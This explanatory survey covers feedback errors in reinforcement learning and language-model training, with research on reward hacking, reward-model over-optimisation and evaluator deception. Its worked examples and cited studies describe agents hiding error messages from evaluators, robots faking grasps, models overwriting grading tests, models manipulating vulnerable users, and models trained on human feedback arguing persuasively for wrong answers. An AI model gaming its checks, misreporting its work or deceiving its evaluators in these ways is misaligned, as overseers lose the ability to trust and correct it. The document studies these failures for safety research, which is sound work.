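This is the biased teacher from earlier, but the bias b is now G_obs − G, which depends on what the evaluator can see and what they believe about what they can't see. With unlimited comparisons, training therefore favours the behaviour with the highest average perceived return.

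Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand covers the object, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot has grasped it, so the perceived return is 0.8 × 10 = 8 whether or not the grasp is real. A robot that always holds its hand in front of the object has a perceived return of 8 and a true return of 0. A second robot tries to grasp the object, succeeds half the time and visibly knocks it away the other half. Its true return averages 5 but its perceived return averages only 4, so training would favour the first robot, which never grasps anything.

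### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of misjudgement. The overestimation error is the amount by which the perceived return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaged over everything an agent does, they satisfy

perceived return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error.

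The two failures are defined by comparing an agent's behaviour with a reference, which is usually the truly best behaviour:

- Deceptive inflation means that the overestimation error is higher than for the reference, and so is the perceived return.
- Overjustification means that the underestimation error is lower than for the reference, but so is the true return. The agent gives up something of value in order to look as good as it is.

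Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on the past week leaves the advisor better informed but uses up the time for planning.

The main theorem compares a behaviour that is best by perceived return, but not by true return, with one that is best by true return, but not by perceived return. If each state always produces the same observation, the first behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher perceived return but a lower true return than the second, so by the equation above it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. Given these returns, a higher overestimation error meets the definition of deceptive inflation,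 and a lower underestimation error meets that of overjustification.

Neither definition mentions intent, so "deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator. The definitions also overlap. The robot with the false grasp has an overestimation error of 8, compared with 0 for the robot that tries, which makes it a clear case of deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, because it has a lower true return and avoids the error the evaluator makes with real grasps, undervaluing each by 2 because they are only 80% sure of it.

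### When hiding an error pays

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a computer. It first installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

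Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another r points, because the evaluator would object to it if they knew. The totals are therefore 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −4 − r for a hidden one.

If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The perceived return of this log is

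(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

A visible failure has a perceived return of −4. Hiding failures therefore earns a higher perceived return than showing them whenever 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure would still train the agent to hide failures, because the 20% chance of an innocent explanation makes silence look better than a visible failure. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and to 10% at r = 45, so an evaluator who cares more about honesty can avoid this with less suspicion.

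The table gives the average returns for r = 1 when the CUDA installation has a 50% or a 10% chance of succeeding. The 50% and 90% after "perceived" are values of p_H.

| After installing the drivers | Success 50%: true | Perceived, p_H 50% | Perceived, p_H 90% | Success 10%: true | Perceived, p_H 50% | Perceived, p_H 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
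| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the best behaviour is to try it and show any errors. An evaluator with 50% suspicion trains the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, the agent learns the best behaviour.

More suspicion from the evaluator does not always help. When the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes it do so. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, whereas trying CUDA with errors hidden produces that log only after a failure and otherwise shows the evaluator a success. At 90% suspicion, the agent learns to try CUDA with errors shown, because stopping would look like a cover-up. This is overjustification, and it has a true return of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

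### When silence looks like success

A second example in the paper is closer to the grasping robot. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for calculations. This time, the log shows nothing if NumPy installs successfully and a message if it fails. The agent can ask for a detailed log that confirms success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it.

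Python alone is worth 1 point, Python with NumPy is worth 6, and a failed attempt to install NumPy brings the total to 0. Using the detailed log subtracts 1 point after a success. If NumPy installs half the time, the best behaviour is to try installing it with the ordinary log, which earns an average of 3 points.

Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions only Python and is 90% sure that NumPy installed silently. The perceived return is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent learns to stop after Python and get credit for installing NumPy too. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce the detailed log, for a true return of 2.5. The agent switches between these two behaviors at 30%, and the ordinary log never looks best to the evaluator at any probability.

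The same could happen with the robot. If evaluators counted a grasp only when they could plainly see it, a false grasp would no longer earn a reward, but the robot might learn to hold objects awkwardly so that its fingers face the camera.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they set. They fitted rewards to its choice probabilities and computed the best behaviour. When they varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties, the behaviour changed where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations for very small problems but doesn't show how people form beliefs or how often they are fooled.

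### What the theory assumes

The agent in this theory sees the full state, while the evaluator sees only observations. These observations depend on the state of the environment, so the theory leaves out agents that report on their own work. The evaluator takes a weighted average over every possible sequence of events and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but they expect real people to do at least as badly as their idealised evaluator.

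The evaluator's beliefs also stay the same throughout training. A person who discovered the false grasp would probably trust later clips less, as OpenAI's researchers presumably did before they added the white lines. If the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, the average perceived return equals the average true return, and the agent has no incentive to mislead. But such an evaluator could judge the agent without watching any clips.

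The theorem also describes the best behaviour after unlimited comparisons. It doesn't predict whether an agent trained on a few hundred labels will find a way to mislead its evaluators, or how long this would take.

### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

When the designer knows a teacher's fixed bias, the learner can account for it and recover the true reward. Here, even if the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs, they can't simply subtract the bias, because it depends on the true returns, which the learner is trying to find.

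In the grasping example, let g be the value of a real grasp and h the value of a false one. The designer knows that the evaluator is 80% sure of a grasp, and suppose the comparisons show that the clip is worth 8 more than one known to be worth nothing. This gives a single equation,

0.8g + 0.2h = 8.

The true values, g = 10 and h = 0, satisfy the equation, but so do g = 0 and h = 40. A robot trained on the second pair would hold its hand in front of the object and never grasp it. More labels of the same kind can't show which pair is correct, because they only make the estimate of 8 more precise.

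Lang and colleagues prove in general that, even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the learner can't rule out changes to the rewards that leave the differences between perceived returns the same. They call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, excluding changes that only add a constant to every return, which don't affect what the agent should do.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, a return of 10 for each fits the feedback as well as 110 for success with errors discarded and −90 for success with errors shown. An agent trained on the second pair of returns would always discard errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the other logs provide enough equations to determine the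 returns.

In four test settings, two for each example, the ordinary method never learned the best behaviour, while a learner given the evaluator's beliefs learned it in three. The ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. This learner failed in one of them, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck. They also construct a case in which rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's limited view.

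When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The designer still has to specify what the evaluator believes about every possible sequence of events, which is impractical for anything much larger than these examples.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether a robot holds the object. The true return is each feature's strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values it, summed over all features. The evaluator's score uses the same values, but applies them to the feature strengths the evaluator believes are present. If the designer knows that an evaluator mistook a false grasp for a real one, the system can attribute the approval to grasping instead of to the position of the hand.

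The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of the feature combinations the evaluator believes they saw can produce every combination that can really occur. This can be true even if the evaluator is wrong about some clips.

In an example from the paper, an evaluator who scores computer code cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code they see contains a vulnerability that they miss. They believe this code is valid and has no other notable features, so their score for it reflects only how much they value validity. Since they never notice a vulnerability, their feedback is equally consistent with a reward function that favours vulnerabilities and one that penalises them.

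A fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, resolves this. Suppose it is also valid and scores −4, while the piece with the missed vulnerability scores 2. The evaluator therefore values a vulnerability at −6. The system can then apply this penalty to the missed vulnerability, even though the evaluator approved of that code. Similarly, one clip that plainly shows a hand in front of an object without holding it could reveal that the evaluators don't value that position.

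This works only if the designer knows which features the evaluator believed were present. Lang and Forré therefore also consider a substitute model that need not match the evaluator's concepts. It must be able to represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model allows. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to infer the true return.

They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI system but leave testing this to later work. Their main results also assume that evaluators can give each observation an exact score, which provides more information than a choice between two clips.

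## Why can a rare error do more harm than a frequent one?

A teacher's error rate depends on what the teacher judges. Researchers usually measure it on the agent's current behaviour, but training moves the agent towards whatever the reward model rates highest. If the teacher overrates something the agent rarely does at first, the measured error rate will be low and will poorly predict how the agent behaves after training.

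### Picking the best of n

Suppose 99% of a robot's early attempts at a task have true returns spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the other 1%, the robot uses a trick with a true return of 0, such as holding its hand between the camera and the object.

Two simulated teachers compare these attempts. The first flips 10% of its labels at random. The second always prefers an attempt that uses the trick to one that doesn't, and labels every other pair correctly. It errs only when exactly one attempt in a pair uses the trick, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of pairs, or about 2%. Its error rate is therefore about a fifth of the first teacher's.

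With enough labels on every pair, the learner can identify which attempt each teacher prefers more often. The first teacher prefers the better attempt 90% of the time, so the ranking learned from it is correct. The ranking learned from the second teacher is also correct, except that it puts the trick at the top. The learner then draws n attempts at random and keeps the one that ranks highest. The trick is among them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

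| Attempts drawn | Chance that the trick is among them | Average true return, first teacher | Average true return, second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 91 | 82 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 | 36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9 | under 0.01 |

Choosing among a few attempts improves the true return with either teacher. With the second teacher, the true return peaks at 82, when the learner chooses among nine or ten attempts. Choosing among more lowers it, even though the teacher's rating of the chosen attempt keeps rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

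Making the trick rarer delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. If 1% of attempts use the trick, the learner is more likely than not to find it within 69 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 used it, that would take about 6,900 attempts, and the teacher's initial error rate would be 0.02%.

Measuring the error rate again after training might not help either. If a share f of attempts use the trick, the second teacher is wrong on 2f(1 − f) of pairs. That is 50% when half the attempts use it, but only 2% when 99% do, because both attempts in most pairs then use the trick. An audit could therefore find the same low error rate at the start, when the robot is still learning, and at the end, when it does almost nothing useful.

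### Random flips leave errors to exploit too

The example favours the first teacher because it assumes an unlimited supply of labels. A reward model trained on few labels contains mistakes, and those mistakes stay fixed while the agent trains on it. If a flipped label makes the reward model overrate some behaviour, the agent receives the inflated reward every time it repeats that behaviour, even though the labelling error was random.

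Suppose a robot can do 1,001 things, one good and 1,000 worthless. A teacher compares each one with a mediocre standard and flips 10% of the labels. The learner picks the one that wins most often, breaking ties at random.

| Labels for each behaviour | Worthless behaviours that win every time, on average | Chance that the learner picks the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 8% |
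| 3 | 1 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 85% |
| 10 | almost none | over 99% |

If each behaviour gets only one label, a 10% error rate ruins the choice between them almost completely. More options make the problem worse, because at the same error rate about ten out of a million worthless behaviours would still have a perfect record after five labels each. Selecting the behaviours with the best labels therefore favours those that benefit from random errors as well as systematic ones.

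When errors are random, each extra label cuts the number of undeserved perfect records by a factor of ten, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of behaviours. But a teacher who always prefers the trick gives it a perfect record no matter how many labels are collected.

*AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, was one of two papers from 2023 that brought this kind of noise into benchmarks for language models. It used language models as simulated annotators and flipped 25% of their labels at random. Long training against the resulting reward model eventually made the replies worse, as it did with human labels. A single, more consistent simulated annotator did not reproduce the decline. Here the random flips made the simulation more realistic because they left errors in the reward model that training could exploit.

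In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues also flipped 25% of labels. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then scored each reply by the lowest of the five ratings or subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. This almost eliminated over-optimisation when the learner picked the best of many replies.

### What an ensemble can't see

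An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging the ratings of five models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and at a correlation of 1 it doesn't fall at all. Taking the lowest rating instead catches an overrated reply only if at least one model rates that reply correctly.

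The second teacher's preference for the trick appears in every label about the trick, so all five models learn it. A method that relies on disagreement between the models therefore does not detect the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because the members shared some of their errors.

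Using different models as judges doesn't ensure independence either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs and models that mark language models' answers. In one of these studies, a panel of nine leading language models carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

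### Two corrupted states are enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* how much harm a few wrong rewards can do. Their agent observes a reward in each state it visits, but in some states the observed reward differs from the true one. One of their examples is a boat in a racing game that gets a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but loses every race.

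Suppose an agent can go to any of 100 states and stay there, and the states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. If that state's true reward is 0.01, and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1, the agent loses 0.99 per step compared with the best choice, even though the other 98 observed rewards are correct.

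An agent that allows for two corrupted states can do just as badly. It cannot tell from its observations which two they are, so the state it ends up preferring may be one of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss per step is 1 − 1/N when N states may be corrupt.

If the corruption has no limit, every agent does badly in some possible world. For every true reward r, there is another world where the true reward is 1 − r and a different corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Even the best agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half the worst-case loss of the worst agent.

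One remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of going to the highest. If q of N states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

For the 100 states above, the agent picks among the 15 that show at least 0.86. At most two of these are corrupt, so the loss is at most 0.26 instead of 0.99. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is 0.06. The guarantee requires many more good states than corrupt ones, and its simple form also assumes that the agent can stay in any state.

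The same idea works against the robot's trick. A learner that picked at random from the top 10% of a large number of attempts would average about 86 with the second teacher. With the first teacher it would average 95, compared with 99.9 for picking the best of 1,000, so this caution lowers the average score when the teacher has no such weakness.

Randomising helps in cases like the boat race because the agent prefers the corrupted states. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would not help if those states were scattered at random.

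Another remedy is to learn about a state from other places. An agent that learns a state's reward only by visiting that state can't discover that the reward is false. If at most q places give false reports, and more than 2q different places report on the same state, the majority must be right. With one bad place, three reports are enough. Repeated reports from the same place don't count as extra reports, just as extra evaluators behind the same camera would not have exposed the false grasp.

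### Many small errors or a few enormous ones

Rewards in these examples have an upper limit. Without one, the outcome can depend on how large the errors get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error, and examine what happens to V as U becomes very large.

Suppose V follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X follows the same curve, independently of V, the most likely way to reach a score of 10 is for each to contribute 5. On average, V makes up half of any high score, so stronger selection keeps producing better replies.

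Now let the error X follow a power law, so that the chance of an error above x is about 1/x³ for large x. The chance of an error above 10 is then about 1 in 1,000, while the chance of a true value above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. A reply that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary reply with a huge error. As the required score rises, the average true value falls back to that of an unselected reply.

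Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with independent light-tailed errors and a true value that has no upper limit, the average true value can grow without limit as training pressure increases. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can instead reach arbitrarily high reward with no gain in true value.

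Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Developers hope that this penalty keeps the model away from replies the reward model misjudges, but it doesn't guarantee this when the errors are heavy-tailed. Under the power law above, the chance of an error over one million is 10⁻¹⁸. A model that raised this chance to 1 in 100,000 would add at least 10 to its average reward, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. The quality of the other 99.999% of its replies would not change.

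Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for sequences with unusually high ratings, but those they found were so improbable that using them for 1% of replies would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They think future reward signals may have heavier tails.

However, optimising against a reward model can lower true quality even when the model's errors have light tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already shown in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that hard optimisation against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the true value, so the replies with the largest errors also tend to be poor.

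Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Ratings are exact for replies more than one standard deviation better or worse than average. For the mediocre replies in between, ratings contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Only about 1 reply in a billion truly deserves a score above 6, but roughly 1 in 1,000 is mediocre and gets such a score by luck. As the learner raises its cutoff, the average true value of the replies it selects levels off. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, while the formula for the normal curve gives 1, but in either case raising the cutoff further eventually stops helping.

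### Random and systematic errors in the same training set-up

Researchers can test these arguments directly by training language models on problems with checkable answers. A program called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, and the model trains on the marks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on long sums with decimals and built different errors into the verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new sums.

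| What the verifier does wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random therefore did little harm, while accepting answers containing the word "python" left both models less accurate than before training. They had learned to write text that looked like Python code and then make up its output. The pattern was the same across three random seeds.

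Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm because the models could start with the word and still do a real calculation. They still stopped improving early, because every answer earned full marks once they all began with "Certainly".

The most frequent error in the study came from a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and it was one of the less harmful errors. At first, the verifier marked nearly all correct answers wrong. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector fail. Both models then learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

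Another comparison shows that removing some of a verifier's errors can make the trained models worse. One verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right value, and another accepted them on only one side. The second made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues think the one-sided error pushed the models towards guessing consistently too high or too low.

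### When a rare trick fades away

In the best-of-n example, the learner always finds a rare trick if it searches long enough. Real training changes behaviour gradually, and a trick can disappear before it takes over. Egashira and colleagues built about 60 verifiers, each of which accepted any answer with a particular three-word phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers with the phrase were more or less correct than the model's other answers to the same question. Four of the results were:

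| Phrase | Answers with the phrase before training | Quality of those answers, relative to the average | Final true reward (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "Reason step by" ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers but was half as common, and the model stopped using it and learned the task almost as well as with a perfect verifier. One reason may be that the verifier gave a correct answer the same mark as a response with the phrase, so the phrase lost its advantage as the model got more sums right. If a teacher compared two behaviours and preferred the phrase to good work, the phrase would not lose its advantage in this way.

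An error also does nothing if the learner never produces an answer that triggers it. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the verifier trained it as well as a perfect one would. The error must also be consistent for the learner to exploit it. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the original models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower.

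Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the trick was about as rare as the robot's. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. They then used reinforcement learning in a setting where a model could overwrite the tests used to grade its work. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Cheating in about 1% of the examples can therefore be enough to cause a collapse, but doesn't always lead to one.

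### How fair are these comparisons?

The random and systematic errors in these experiments did not occur at the same rate. The random verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers made more errors at the start than most of the systematic verifiers, which makes its mild effect more striking. A strict comparison, however, would keep the error rate the same and change only the kind of error.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different kinds of random error at a fixed error rate of 10%. Flipping the marks of individual answers did more harm than flipping the marks of all the answers to a question together, though most of these settings had only one or two runs. When they used language models as verifiers, the best score fell from 0.900 with correct marks to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter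 one, but these two verifiers also differed in how often they erred.

In at least one comparison at equal rates, random errors did more harm than systematic ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the answer key with either random numbers or wrong answers written by a language model. The model being trained learned nothing useful from a fully random key. With a key made up entirely of the language model's answers, it still improved, but ended about 9 points below a model trained on the correct key. A random number between 1 and 1,000 hardly ever matches anything the model writes, so there is almost nothing to reward. In the other key, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were actually correct. Each question also had its own wrong answer, so there was no single trick to learn.

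Experiments with verifiers also understate the harm that random errors do in preference learning. A verifier marks each answer separately, so a random mistake affects only that answer, whereas a reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons keeps its accidental mistakes throughout training. Even with verifiers, random errors can do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of questions marked the wrong way round, compared with 76% with correct marks, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were marked wrongly.

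When errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the learner can adjust for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a verifier accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of correct ones. With their correction, models did nearly as well as models trained on clean marks. The same kind of correction failed on the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's experiment, even when the learner was given the true error rates.

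Evidence from errors that were not introduced deliberately is more scattered, but much of it fits the selection argument. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve any answer with a confident opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In contrast, programming tests that let some wrong programs pass raised the training score by about 8 points without affecting the model's real ability. The model did not learn to produce more of those programs. The survey's evidence is narrow, since 44 of its 46 training studies used a Qwen model.

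### Learning which users to mislead

A weakness can also be rare because few of the people who give feedback have it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings modelled on everyday use. When only 2% of the users rewarded manipulative replies, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users and behaved properly with the rest.

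This differs from the robot's trick, which the teacher always overrates. A model that manipulated everyone would gain approval from 2% of users and might lose it from the other 98%, so it can get more approval by telling the two groups apart. Manipulating only the vulnerable users is also harder to detect. If an inspector read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users, there would be a 13% chance that none of those users were vulnerable. A reward model that averaged over all users with no information about them could hardly teach such a distinction, but a language model can pick up clues about the user from the conversation.

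### People become worse judges of a model trained to please them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback, with no planted weakness and no instruction to deceive, has the same effect on real people.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from a public website. In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they watched how people checked programs. People usually tried two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded any program in training that passed the two simplest tests.

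Thirty-five people from a freelancing site then judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Answers, reward model for this task | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
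| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models' answers and programs more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task's own reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for, so faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

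The evaluators came from the same pool throughout, so their error rate rose because what they were judging changed. In the first column, the error rate passed 50%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

The time limit explains part of the high error rates, because nobody can carefully read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the reward model in the first column was based on judgements people had made of such arguments without a time limit, and training on those judgements still produced a model that misled other people.

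## Do human labellers err as simulated teachers do?

People may make different errors from a simulated teacher even when they judge robots and games rather than the output of a model trained to please them. Researchers can check this by training the same learner once on human labels and once on simulated ones, or by comparing people's choices with the formula meant to predict them.

### The same learner with human and simulated labels

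On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on 700 human labels with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. On most tasks, human labels were between half as effective as oracle labels and equally effective. On the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels performed about as well as agents trained on 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as agents trained on 3,300. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

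The team suggests that the loss came from contractors' mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven labelling rates, which may have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. A flip rate can't simulate this last problem because it affects which situations get labelled, not whether each label is correct. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing.

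Human labels did better than the oracle's on two tasks: Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to walk, and the racing game Enduro. In Enduro, an agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it has little success to learn from. The human labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat even one trained on the game's real score.

In the robotics tasks, people and the oracle sometimes judged clips by different criteria. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer an Ant that was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties, and they think this explains the better result with human labels. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, they told contractors that being near for a while and then far away was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, an arm that spends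 half the clip 2 cm away and half 10 cm away earns the same as one that stays 6 cm away. The oracle would score this as a tie, but a contractor who followed the instructions would prefer the second arm. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the instructions rather than human error.

### Random flips explain only part of the loss

The 2017 method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether random mistakes could explain the difference between human and simulated labels. Their agents learned nine Atari games from an expert's demonstrations and then from comparisons. Human labels gave similar results to simulated labels in most games, better results in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

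The human labellers erred on 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added random errors to the oracle's labels at these rates, performance changed little in most games but suffered seriously in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers using a Mistake teacher with a realistic error rate would therefore have predicted some of the trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, but not the losses in Breakout and Pong.

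Ibarz and colleagues attribute those losses to labellers who, in Pong and Breakout, cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned from their labels sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The labellers were trying to help, but their labels still introduced an error that an agent could exploit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, the labeller penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements. The same habit of rewarding apparent progress had helped in Enduro.

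Some human errors resemble those of B-Pref's teachers. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. This error resembles that of the Equal teacher, which treats small differences as ties. Over longer stretches of play, the learned reward still agreed well with the score.

The error rate of 5% to 10% is also hard to interpret. If a mistake means any label that contradicts the game's score, the figure includes deliberate answers, such as preferring a clip without a death. A simulated teacher that flips the same share of labels at random would then make more accidental errors than people do, and would not reproduce their consistent preferences.

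### When crowd workers do better than the oracle

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers compared clips from existing recordings of behaviour. The agents then learned from these recordings without trying anything new (offline learning).

The table compares the workers' labels with an oracle's, using three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model: a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that can take the rest of the clip into account. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert's.

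| Tasks and algorithm | Simple network, oracle | Simple network, crowd | Transformer, oracle | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Walking and running, CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Walking and running, TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Mazes, IQL | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Mazes, CQL | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Mazes, TD3BC | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
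| Robot hand, IQL | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
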